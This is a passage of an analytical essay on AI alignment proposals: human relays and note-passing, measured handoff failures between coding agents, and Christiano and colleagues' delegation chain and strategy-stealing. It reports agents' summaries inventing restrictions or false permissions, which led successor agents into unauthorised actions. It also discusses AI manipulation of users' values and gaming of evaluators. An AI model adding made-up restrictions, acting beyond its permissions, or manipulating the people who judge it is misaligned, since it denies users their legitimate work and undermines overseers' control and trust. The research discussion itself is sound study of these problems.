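Some decisions about values can be worked out in steps that each leave only a short result to pass on. Supporters of amplification sometimes give the example of choosing a house. One copy checks the safety of a neighbourhood, another checks its prices, and others combine the reports into a ranking. Pettigrew's formula for deciding whether to adopt also suits a relay. Copies could spend a year refining his ratings and the weight he gives his later self, and the note they pass on would still fit on one line.

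Arguments are often easy to pass on too. A copy who spends all day finding a counterexample to a moral principle can describe it in a paragraph, and the next copy can see in a minute why it counts against the principle.

But reflection also reopens old questions. Suppose that after 200 days, someone decides that a friend who told them a lot about parenthood is unreliable. If their notes record only "14 points in favour of adopting", they can't tell how many came from the friend. A better note would list the source of every judgement and the assumptions behind it, since those could also turn out to be wrong. As with the list of packages, any item might matter later, so the note grows with the history.

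An archive can help, because the copy can read a one-page summary each morning and look up the old records only if something reopens a question. This wouldn't work for the random function, which requires one reader to take in the whole string, but an unreliable friend affects only part of the record. So for questions that people settle by argument, moral reflection is probably closer to the running total than to the random function.

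Other results of a long history are hard to write down. A judge who has heard a thousand cases may notice at once that a witness is frightened, and a list of signs wouldn't give a new judge the same ability. A copy can learn from a note that they spent last week grieving and still not feel the grief. Losing a mood can be an advantage, since a fresh copy isn't tired or still angry about yesterday's argument, but people can also discover through grief what they cared about.

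Lived experience raises a similar problem, because Mary could not have learned what red looks like from a note. But the condition requires only that the copy respond as the long-lived person would, and a note reading "you will be glad you did this" may be enough to produce the same choice. It is less likely to produce the same response to a question its author didn't anticipate. And if an experience takes longer than a day, someone must have it before a relay can pass it on.

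### A textbook by people who know no calculus

Christiano's example of writing a textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a particularly hard case for a relay. Each writer has one day and has never encountered calculus. The natural approaches all require at least one writer to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to any of them in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many writers, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

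Notes are of limited help. A writer can leave a definition of a derivative, but the next writer needs practice to use it, and the later chapters depend on months of such practice. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy, and that ordinary methods of collaboration mostly didn't address it.

If the starting policy is a language model that has read physics textbooks, the writers can ask it for help with physics. It is harder to see what they could ask it if the task is to explain a moral view that the person would reach only after years of thought, because no textbook explains that view.

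In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky gives a similar example. His agents run for at most a day, start knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating the enormous table of second derivatives that describes it in full. He chose this method because, although acceleration gives an everyday picture of second derivatives, he knew of none that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design.

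The agents could succeed by carrying out, one step at a time, a program that is itself intelligent. Yudkowsky compares such agents to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The system would invent the method, but the agents' good intentions wouldn't affect how it was used, because none of them would understand it. He borrows John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages without knowing any Chinese. The room as a whole can order dinner, but the person inside can't use it to ask for the food they like.

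This problem is more serious for values than for engineering. An optimisation method can work even if its inventors did not understand it, but a verdict about what someone values is supposed to reflect that person's own judgement. If every copy only follows rules, it is hard to say whose judgement the final answer expresses.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he still expected even short-lived people to converge on good enough answers. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far mental work can be divided, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them experimentally.

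"Good enough" is a lower standard than the third premise uses. A relay of Pettigrews might settle on a sensible view about adoption that differs from the one he would reach after another decade of thought. Agreement among the copies would also be weak evidence that they were right. They all start with the same outlook, so they may agree because none of them has had time to change it much.

### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

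Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried to find out how far thinking can be divided. Its *Factored Cognition* describes solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from people who don't know the big picture. In its *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, each helper works for 15 minutes and never returns. If enough such helpers could solve any problem, they could do tasks that take people years of learning without that learning. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that such helpers can't solve every problem, but kept this as a target because aiming for it might lead to useful methods.

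In a talk, Ought (2018) explained the set-up, in which each helper gets a question and a scratchpad and can pass smaller questions to other helpers. Helpers can also send pointers to longer texts, so one can ask why a character in a novel crashed a car and point to the novel instead of copying it out. Like Hubinger's tree of copies, this system can run any computer program. If it can't solve a problem, that is because the helpers couldn't work out which program to run.

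Ought considered an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook one of the hardest cases. A normal reader has solved many easier exercises by then and picked up habits of thought. A team of 15-minute helpers would need an explicit substitute for those habits, and Ought wasn't sure how to provide one. Ought also accepted that making every step explicit changes how people think. With values, this might favour considerations that are easy to put into words over ones that a person feels strongly but can't explain.

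Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes a simpler arrangement that Ought tested between September and November 2018. Volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of smaller whole numbers. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before another took over. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four.

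That is a poor result, but the players had little time. They spent an average of 72 minutes in total on each puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. The players were also new to this way of working, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone.

The longest chain, in which forty-one people spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle, is more informative. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end. Finding it required a player to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes. Adding more players didn't solve this because each had the same time limit.

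One player later said that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading them could take the whole turn. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the puzzle. Several players spent their turns tidying the notes for later players.

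A relay working on a moral question could also leave self-contained jobs, such as finding the strongest objection to a principle. The equivalent of the faulty line would be an early assumption that looks harmless in every note, such as that the interests of future people don't count. Someone thinking for a year might eventually notice that this assumption was behind several conclusions they disliked, but a copy who sees one conclusion at a time might miss it.

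Notes can also make the next person worse at the task. In a related experiment mentioned in the discussion of the post, people tried to improve their use of a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked sometimes hurt the next person's performance, possibly because they stopped experimenting too soon. A confident note about why a moral question is settled could have the same effect.

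Small errors matter most when every step depends on the one before. The research group EleutherAI's *factored cognition* tested GPT-3, an early language model, on arithmetic problems with nested brackets. Working in separate steps instead of answering directly raised accuracy from 15 to 66 percent on the simplest problems, but only from 2 to 17 percent at three levels of nesting. One wrong step ruins the answer, so even if each of 100 steps is right 99 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chains will be right throughout. Errors matter less in a running total of moral considerations, because one bad score out of a hundred barely changes the total.

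The human experiments are weak evidence against dividing thought among helpers, because supporters of amplification had in mind enormous trees of helpers, made practical by machine learning, and never expected a few dozen people to replace an expert. But the experiments do show that problems one person can easily solve in an afternoon can be very hard to solve when the work passes from person to person.

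### AI agents that leave notes for their successors

AI agents now routinely work in relays. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long task must replace its history with a summary or start again from saved files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project in which each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

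In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how well notes replace the history they describe. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a new agent take over. The new agent always received the partly edited files. In some runs, it also received a written summary, notes in a fixed format, or the complete record of what the first agent had done. The table shows how often each of three successor models then solved the task.

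| Successor | Files only | With a summary | With fixed-format notes | With the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

Reading the full record is the closest a new agent can come to having done the work itself. The notes provided most of the benefit of the full record for Qwen, about two-thirds for Devstral, and a quarter or less for Gemma. The gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. For all the successors, however, the typical number of steps fell by 20 to 46 percent with notes and by 57 to 59 percent with the full record.

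The notes also shortened the typical opening prompt, from about 87,000 characters with the full record to about 10,000 with either kind of note. This is encouraging for relays on tasks like these, where the files preserve much of the earlier work and the agent can run tests to check whether a note is right, but someone reading a note about their own values has no such test.

Summaries do much worse when any detail might matter later. Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 items to Anthropic's summarising service for developers and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A standard data structure of the same size, designed for such questions, made far fewer errors, so lack of space wasn't the problem. Anthropic says its own agents face the underlying difficulty, because they have to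 choose what to remember before they know what comes next.

Notes can also contain things that never happened. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. On new tasks, two small models invented or overstated a restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries, and claimed a permission they didn't have in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary included only a conditional approval. The next agent made the change in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the sentence about conditional approval with neutral filler.

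Across two sets of runs, replacing such false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, although Chu chose this combined analysis after seeing the data. In a later set, the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing false restrictions had no clear effect on new tasks, perhaps because the rest of the summary could lead the next agent to the same mistake.

Even error rates this low add up over the many handovers in a long relay. If people overstated their conclusions as often as these models overstated restrictions, a year of daily notes would contain between four and nine such errors. "I'm inclined to think the promise doesn't bind me" could become "the promise doesn't bind me", and later copies would build on it. Better instructions can reduce these errors. When Chu replaced a vague sentence about approvals in the agents' instructions with one that explained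 where requirements come from, false restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent of summaries.

One long session isn't always better than several short ones, at least for AI agents. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that worked for tens of hours. With automatic summaries alone, they became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Restarting them every hour helped, with a five-minute warning to update their memory files. Engram, a system described in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026), also uses fresh starts. Each new agent gets a short digest of earlier findings and an archive to search, much like the arrangement that would help someone reopen an old moral question.

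Some of these problems are temporary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that developers added restarts for one model because it finished tasks too early as it neared its context limit, but that such fixes can become outdated as models improve. A larger context window would also let an agent read more of its predecessors' records. Neither change would lengthen a person's day, although a better model could write clearer notes for that person.

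### Knowledge that people cannot write down

A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. The alignment researcher Wei Dai used this example to argue that dividing up work can destroy knowledge. Like the connections in a trained neural network, a translator's skill can only be used by giving it something to work on. If one helper sees the first three words of a French sentence and another sees the next three, neither can use most of what they know about French.

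Dai thought that people's understanding of what others want works in much the same way. Someone who asks for help rarely mentions everything that matters to them. A good assistant fills the gaps with what they know about that person and about people in general, and can tell when to stop and check. Few assistants could write down how they do this. Dai expected that helpers who saw only fragments of a request would take it too literally and often miss that it had more than one meaning.

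How much is lost depends on how much each helper sees. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes overseers who can read any request in ordinary language from those who can read only inputs from a fixed, finite list. A person with a complete letter and a whole day to work on it can use nearly all of their social understanding. Dai's objection is much stronger against a system that restricts overseers to such a list.

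The list is a strict version of the precaution Nguyen describes, which keeps inputs too small to corrupt a copy. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade them all. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano measures a message's complexity as −log µ, where µ is the probability of producing that message under a particular way of choosing messages at random. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million messages chosen this way contained no successful attack, but would feel unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. That puts the limit of safe complexity somewhere between about 27 and 100 bits.

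Christiano, who credits Dai with the translation example, accepts that dividing up the work would make translations worse, but proposes to do it anyway. The system might eventually know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies could still recover what the system had lost by learning from dictionaries, books and human experts.

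Dai had two doubts about this. First, if the helpers contribute only simple, literal steps, training a model directly on the books might work just as well. Second, learning from experts brings the original problem back, because a long question might manipulate the expert, while a short one would use little of the expert's knowledge. In reply to a related point, Christiano argued that amplification could still turn a procedure that works but is hopelessly slow into a fast one, and that asking people even short questions offers more than handwritten rules.

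Christiano also imagined a written record of someone's values, with entries for different situations. Each entry would describe what the person mostly cares about and what might change their mind, with a large body of further notes behind every term. Dai replied that people start with an advantage over any such record because they have expectations about human values, partly inherited and partly learned over a lifetime, and revise them in ways that nobody knows how to write down.

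H brings those expectations to every session, so a fresh copy needs notes only about whatever a year of reflection would have added. A running total of a thousand considerations takes only 15 bits, well within Christiano's safe range. A record with further notes on every term is far outside that range unless the copies read it in fragments, and then they lose much of the understanding they would need to interpret it.

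## Judging one day at a time by delegating to later selves

A relay needs notes because each copy of the person forgets the earlier days. Someone living an ordinary life remembers those days, and in ten years may understand their own values better than any relay could. An AI that has to act today can't wait that long, but it might be able to act on behalf of that person's future self before anyone knows what the future self will think.

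In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketch a way to do this. The paper is mainly about a different problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows. They don't present the sketch as precise, or even as necessarily desirable, but they use it to argue that truthful answers to simple questions might be enough to give a very powerful AI an acceptable goal.

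### Truthful answers to simple questions

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose video looks best to the owner. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look just as good on camera as one that keeps the real diamond safe. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have taken the swap into account. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the AI to report such facts when the owner asks.

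Training the AI on questions that people can check may not teach it to report what it knows, because an AI that reports whatever a person watching the video would believe would also pass. Its answers would differ from those of an AI that reports what it knows only when the video fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Christiano and colleagues had not solved this problem, and the proposal assumes that someone will solve it.

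The assumed solution covers only questions that the person already understands and that have clear answers. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain control what he says. If he names Paris as the capital of France, the AI shouldn't say that he did so because he learned it at school. But if someone asks him for a random number and the machines make him say seven, the AI is allowed to attribute his answer to chance, because people expect no better explanation. An AI that meets this standard can therefore miss interference that looks like chance.

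### A chain of delegates

Suppose Nora has an AI that answers such questions truthfully. On Monday, she can't say what the world should be like in a thousand years. She might need to know whether some alien form of life matters morally, and perhaps nobody yet has the concepts to decide that. But she can judge the next 24 hours. The AI might tell her that she will get a meal on Tuesday if it locks her door and miss one if it doesn't, and she would probably prefer the future with the meal.

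The proposal builds a goal for the AI out of judgements like this:

1. Nora looks at the people she could hand over to in the futures the AI is considering, and picks the one whose decisions she trusts most. This will usually be herself a day later. She can pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person will decide more wisely.
2. Her delegate picks another delegate in the same way. The first delegate doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
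3. This repeats many times. If it goes well, the delegates gradually become wiser.
4. Eventually, a delegate understands enough to judge the far future. The AI takes whichever action today it predicts this last delegate would like most.

Christiano and colleagues add several refinements. Because the future is uncertain, Nora chooses between probability distributions over delegates, and the procedure needs a rule for combining the views of all the people who might result. They think finding this rule is solvable but not straightforward. Each delegate would also judge what is happening in the world, instead of leaving everything to the last one. AI assistants could help Nora by debating which delegate to choose.

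Christiano's original example also limits each session to a day, but here Nora uses the day only to decide whether she trusts tomorrow's Nora to continue, so nobody has to discover her final values in that time.

In 2012, Christiano made a related proposal that defined an AI's goal as the output of an exact program that would have to run for an extremely long time. He later explained that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The proposal also relied on hypothetical people in very unusual circumstances, who might reach bad conclusions. The delegates in the 2021 version live in the real world, with an AI to protect them.

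### Pointing to a value without knowing it

A woman with no grandchildren can leave her house to her eldest grandchild. Her executor can repair the roof and pay the insurance without knowing who that will be. The will refers to a person nobody can yet identify, just as the chain refers to what Nora will eventually conclude without specifying it.

The random function f shows that an AI can point to an answer without knowing it. No three-second session can reveal the value of f at 0110. But an AI could aim to do whatever the person says once someone has time to read out all four bits, and keep both possibilities open until then. The AI would still not know the answer, so the proposal does not dispute the first three premises. It challenges the fourth by suggesting that an AI without the knowledge may not be seriously worse.

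This works only if the AI can act sensibly before it learns the answer. Christiano and colleagues think it needs to understand almost nothing about what people will eventually want. It has to keep them safe, gain influence that they can later use for any goal, and use that influence once they have decided. It can predict that Nora would be unhappy to find herself powerless in 30 years without predicting her views on animal suffering. Language models have a poor record at forecasting how individuals change their minds, but this is therefore a smaller problem here than for an AI that tries to work out Nora's final views in advance.

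The AI still has to make some difficult predictions. It needs to know what Nora means by being safe and how she wants to develop, and it has to reason about a long series of delegates. Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI seeking power for itself would face a similar problem, since it would gather resources for future copies of itself, which would gather more for later copies. They hope that an equally capable AI working for Nora could do the same kind of reasoning.

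They are less sure that an AI could answer conditional questions, such as what Nora would say next week if it did one thing now and another later. A reader pointed out that the chain could lead to a delegate in a very unlikely future, which an AI might never otherwise need to understand. Christiano replied that he imagined delegating to people very similar to those who will actually exist. This makes the predictions easier but rules out some of the more unusual ways Nora might become wiser.

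Pointing also works better for decisions that can be put off. A decision about distant galaxies can wait for centuries, but Pettigrew will eventually be too old to adopt a child. An AI could help him keep that option open for a few years. If his later selves are still thinking when it closes, they will by default have decided not to adopt.

### Ten years of handovers

At any link, someone may choose a delegate who goes wrong. Suppose the chance of this is p at every link, the mistakes are independent, and no later delegate can correct them. Then a chain of n links has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no mistakes. For ten years of daily links, n is 3,650.

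| Chance of a mistake at each link | Chance of no mistakes in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 96.4% |
| 0.01% | 69.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% |

One mistake in a thousand judgements would be a very good record for most people, but nearly every chain with that error rate would fail. Longer links would mean fewer handovers, and Christiano has also described the chain in yearly steps, in which he relies on a person in 2028 to judge whether 2029 looks good, then on a person in 2029 to judge 2030. Ten yearly links with a 0.5 percent error rate would have a 95 percent chance of no mistakes. But it is harder to tell whether someone will be all right after a year than after a day, so the error rate for each link would probably be higher.

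The table is too pessimistic in one way because it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose one person in a thousand has a blind spot that spoils every link, and everyone else chooses perfectly. The average error rate is still 0.1 percent, but 99.9 percent of chains contain no mistakes. However, people with the blind spot have little chance of recovering, because all their later selves share it.

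The assumption that nobody can correct a mistake matters even more. People do leave cults and notice that a friend has been a bad influence. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 percent per day, but anyone who has gone wrong has a 1 percent chance each day of getting back on course. After ten years, about 91 percent of people would be on course, compared with 2.6 percent if nobody could recover. If the daily chance of recovery were also 0.1 percent, about half would be on course.

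Many mistakes are also small shifts rather than complete failures. If Nora's views move one unit a day, randomly up or down a scale, they will typically be about 60 units from where they started after ten years, because random steps mostly cancel out. If something pushes them one unit in the same direction every day, they will move 3,650 units. A slight but constant influence could therefore do more harm than much larger random errors, and Nora would find it hard to notice on any one day.

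Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the chain off course, but they call this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable because ordinary life already depends on the same kind of "bucket brigade". People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they trust that later self to make the next choices. Anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions eventually relies on thousands of these handovers. People whom an AI protects while they develop can still be as cautious as they were before.

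This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that long chains are hopeless in general, but the comparison with ordinary life is incomplete because people don't search through thousands of possible tomorrows for the most trustworthy version of themselves. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 possible Noras, and one in a thousand has a hidden flaw that also makes her seem exceptionally wise. About ten of the candidates would have the flaw, so choosing the wisest-looking Nora would almost certainly select one of them, even though a random choice would almost certainly avoid them. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest that Nora could delegate to a range of people when she suspects this kind of problem.

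### When to trust a later self

Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* defines more exactly the trust that each link requires. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects she would adopt them after learning what they are. A principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that people should always endorse their own future opinions in this way, so if Nora learns that she will think something 80 percent likely next year, she should think it 80 percent likely now.

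If every delegate fully endorsed the next on every question, Nora would have reason to endorse the last delegate's beliefs. But the principle has exceptions. Commenting on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026), Demski mentions forgetting what one had for lunch, getting drunk and being gaslit. Many people also refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it satisfies the principle, and says what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

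A result about delegating to AI systems suggests how strict this trust might need to be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when an AI's values differ from a person's, delegating every decision to it requires near-perfect alignment, even if both reason ideally and their reasoning is transparent. Nora's values on Monday and Tuesday are probably close enough, but her Monday values may be very different from those of the last delegate, who judges everything. The comparison is loose, since Nora hopes that her values will improve. She would have to tell improvement from corruption, and she would have only one day at a time to do it.

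### An advertisement that works five years later

Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. Suppose Nora watches it on Monday. On Tuesday, she has eaten, feels well and seems unchanged, so Monday's Nora delegates to her. Five years later, she decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Nothing looked wrong on any single day, and the Nora who is the last delegate approves of the result.

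The AI may truthfully answer every question Nora asks and still not warn her. It only needs to explain what she already understands, and she doesn't understand how advertisements affect her values over five years. She can't tell a carefully designed influence from chance. A persuasive conversation could cause the same problem, as could, more exotically, a virus that slowly changes what people care about.

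The proposed remedy relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully, and it works without anyone having to identify the manipulation. Suppose Nora could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no strong preference between them beforehand. If 999 of the resulting Noras think a world full of paperclips is terrible and one thinks it is wonderful, the AI should go by the majority. It compares futures that looked equally good to Nora in advance, and gives little weight to a conclusion that depends on which of those futures happened.

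A commenter on Byrnes's post considers a less extreme case. An AI can show someone a series of experiences that change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. The first moves them half a unit towards one animal, the second a quarter of a unit, the third an eighth, and so on. If each experience is equally likely to favour either animal, the person's possible later selves are spread evenly from one unit towards cats to one unit towards dogs. Their average is where the person began, so the AI gains nothing by choosing a clever order.

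The result is less clear if one experience moves people a full unit towards cats and none moves them towards dogs. Giving equal weight to having the experience and not having it produces an average shift of half a unit. But the experience might deserve less weight if it is complicated to arrange, or more if it is hard to avoid. The weights partly determine the person's resulting values, much as the allocation of seats could decide the vote in a parliament of possible selves. Another commenter accepts that a person's values have to determine which possible paths count, and hopes that the values and the choice of paths could be worked out together until they agree.

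The comparison also has to include the right alternatives. If the marketer is another AI, Nora's AI must consider what the marketer might have done instead, even though it may not know what options the marketer considered. With two manipulators, varying the actions of one may make no difference, because the other will succeed if the first fails. Christiano suggests varying all of their decisions at once, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. Christiano and colleagues say that formalizing the idea would involve many complications, and that reasoning about such alternatives may remain an open problem even if someone solves the problem of truthful answers.

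The remedy can also remove good influences. Suppose Nora would reject factory farming only after a chance conversation with a particular friend. Most of her possible later selves never have that conversation, so it has little effect on their average view. When a reader raised this objection, Christiano agreed that the method would filter out anything that significantly changes people's values unless they specifically want it. Nora can decide in advance that she wants to hear her friend's arguments, but the proposal doesn't help her tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating her.

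This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to reach values-upon-reflection, because insights can be as rare as successful manipulations. Nora can ask for kinds of influence she already trusts, such as good books and honest critics. But Callard's music student has only a vague idea of what she is trying to learn to love, and other people don't know in advance that a subject will matter to them.

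Byrnes doubts that any precise rule can separate manipulation from good advice, since even plain facts can change what someone wants. A rule that an AI must not care what people end up believing wouldn't work either, because a good teacher notices where students are confused and tries to change their minds. Byrnes also argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a picture of free will in which a person's choices have no earlier causes. That picture might be of little use to an AI that could predict people very well.

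The averaging method doesn't need a definition of manipulation, which is an advantage if Byrnes is right. The commenter who gave the example of cats and dogs describes it as a different way to empower people, in which a person has power if the AI does what they would fairly robustly like, even after they learn more and even in futures where the AI had acted differently. But the commenter expects very bad results in the limit of extremely intelligent AI if people only ever delegate to future humans, and hopes that they would delegate to a trustworthy AI before AI reaches that point. The commenter also recalls that Lukas Finnveden, who thought about the proposal further, came to believe that the 2021 sketch wasn't enough.

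### Judges who are easy to please

An AI can also get good reviews by persuading Nora's later selves to be content with very little. This may be easier than gaining useful influence for her, which may require making money in a competitive economy. Any AI whose goal is to please the people who will live in a future has a reason to make them easy to please.

To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues separate the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. A delegate in one possible future judges another by asking the present AI what would happen there. If the AI made everyone in the second future cheerful about being poor, the delegate would still see that they were poor. Manipulating the inhabitants therefore doesn't improve the score. Researchers had already suggested a similar separation for training AI systems by reward.

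The judges' preferences may differ from those of everyone in the future they are judging. They may also favour their own future. A Pettigrew who has adopted a child may choose the future with that child in it, whatever he thinks about the original decision. Christiano recognised this problem in a discussion of the proposal. A delegate who discovers an early mistake might not want to report it, because the AI would then avoid the future in which that delegate exists.

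The AI needs these reports because some bad decisions become apparent only later. Christiano and colleagues describe a delegate who finds that the AI can't get them food for the night and wishes it had acted differently earlier. The AI should predict that complaint and use it to choose better now. Christiano hoped that most delegates would just say what they wanted next, without knowing that their answers might lead the AI to choose another future. He didn't think this would work in every case, since people who become wiser may realise that something in their past went wrong. Christiano and colleagues think the basic idea of separating the judges can probably work, but they don't give a complete procedure.

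### Thinking in unfamiliar conditions

People's judgement might deteriorate without anyone manipulating them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change in the air's composition that has no immediate effect but very slowly drives people mad. Each day's delegate seems fine to the previous day's. By the time the damage is obvious to an outsider, the delegates may be discussing matters so remote from ordinary experience that nobody today can tell their conclusions are mad.

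Averaging over possible futures makes this problem worse. If 990 out of 1,000 possible atmospheres slowly cause madness, most conclusions are mad and the sane ones look like the result of manipulation. Normal air protects good thinking and the marketer's advertisement corrupts it, but the averaging rule treats them alike because both are unusual conditions that lead to unusual conclusions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore let other evidence override the average. For example, they see more reason to trust a future's conclusions if it keeps people in conditions much closer to the ones humans are adapted to. They don't give the same advantage to whatever would happen by default, because a hostile AI may have arranged the default. The AI could protect people from strange air without knowing why it harms them, either by keeping them away from risky changes or by agreeing with other AIs to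 introduce new conditions slowly. Christiano and colleagues regard this mainly as a general problem of rapid technological change, and think fairly simple caution would be enough at first.

Caution is easier to define for air than for moral thinking. People have done most of their moral thinking in small groups, with short lives and little information, and under those conditions many accepted slavery. Better education and contact with distant cultures were once unfamiliar conditions too. A rule that strongly favoured past conditions could prevent the growth that the chain is supposed to allow, while a weak one might let the delegates deteriorate. Nora would have to decide which unfamiliar conditions to accept, such as daily help from an AI that predicts what she will become.

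## Whether an AI that lacks this knowledge is good enough

Nora's AI has to serve her for years before anyone knows what she will finally value. According to the fourth premise, such an AI is seriously worse than one that already knows. Christiano rejected this in the same 2016 appendix where he raised the problem. He argued that an AI can grasp three basic facts with only a minimal understanding of human values:

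1. People don't want anything terrible to happen.
2. They want to stay in control of the AI systems they build.
3. They don't want their AI to fall behind its competitors. It should fight as hard as it can to keep its influence over the world, as long as it respects the first two facts.

An interviewer can learn these things in less than a day. Whatever Pettigrew decides about adopting a child, he presumably doesn't want his house to burn down, wants to be able to dismiss his assistant, and would rather not be poor. An AI that acts on these preferences can look after him and learn his other values as he works them out.

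Christiano admitted that an AI without a detailed understanding of what people consider terrible has to be especially conservative, or else risk doing terrible things in the short term. He didn't think this would be catastrophic "in the scheme of things", but that is a judgement about the long run, and people could still be badly harmed in the meantime. The severity of the loss depends on how much of importance happens before the AI has learned enough.

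### What the unknown function is about

How harmful it is not to know the random function f depends on what its outputs represent, and Christiano considered three cases. If the outputs are arbitrary bits, not knowing them is harmless, because nobody has a reason to prefer the true value of f(0110) to any other.

If the bits encode a person's values, the three basic facts are supposed to make up for what the AI doesn't know about those values. For example, Pettigrew's AI may not know whether 0110 means "adopt", but it can try to keep both choices open until he decides.

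The worst case is that the missing knowledge is about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A rival that already has this knowledge may then win before the AI acquires it. For example, a well-intentioned AI that can't forecast a drought may lose its user's farm to an AI that can.

This third case is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If the person is the only source of f, rivals can't find it elsewhere and would also need longer sessions with that person. But an AI can get most knowledge about acting effectively from books and experiments, or by checking whether its predictions come true. A team of one-day writers who have never met calculus may be unable to explain general relativity, but a rival that trains directly on physics could learn it. This is a good reason to worry that capability amplification will be less competitive than other training methods,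 but not to think that ignorance of values is dangerous.

The cases can overlap, though. Knowing what people will come to want is useful to anyone who sells things or runs for office. If a company can predict better than Pettigrew's own AI how he would react to meeting a particular child, the company can use that knowledge to influence him. His AI is then worse at protecting him because it doesn't know his values well enough.

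### Gathering influence before choosing a goal

An AI that waits for its user to decide is of little use if a rival owns everything by then. Christiano took up this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gets them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources and power that their owner can later use for whatever goals they settle on.

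Suppose people with trustworthy AI systems control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1 percent. If the assumption holds, people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future, even if they spend the first century undecided about how to use it.

A simple game shows why this might be true. A hundred players start in identical positions and compete for shares of a fixed prize. Ninety-nine of them form a team, and one plays alone. If every member of the team uses the lone player's strategy, no player has an advantage, so each can expect 1% of the prize and the team can expect 99%. A cleverer strategy doesn't help the lone player, because the team can use it too.

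The game leaves out a lot. Its prize is fixed, whereas a real war can destroy what both sides want. People need food and air, so their position is never identical to a computer's. Jessica Taylor proved the formal results behind the argument, but they cover only narrow classes of games, and one assumes that the team knows the other players' strategies beforehand.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about board games. In some games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too, without watching the second player or copying their moves. Similarly, Christiano imagines an AI that finds good plans for its user with whatever planning methods a rival would have used.

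Wei Dai objected that a rival plans towards a definite goal, such as making paperclips, while the user's AI has no long-term goal. Christiano replied that the assumption is precisely that good plans for having a long-term impact can be turned into plans for acquiring flexible influence. A paperclip maker needs energy, computers and allies, and so does almost anyone who hasn't yet decided what they want. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that serves many long-term goals.

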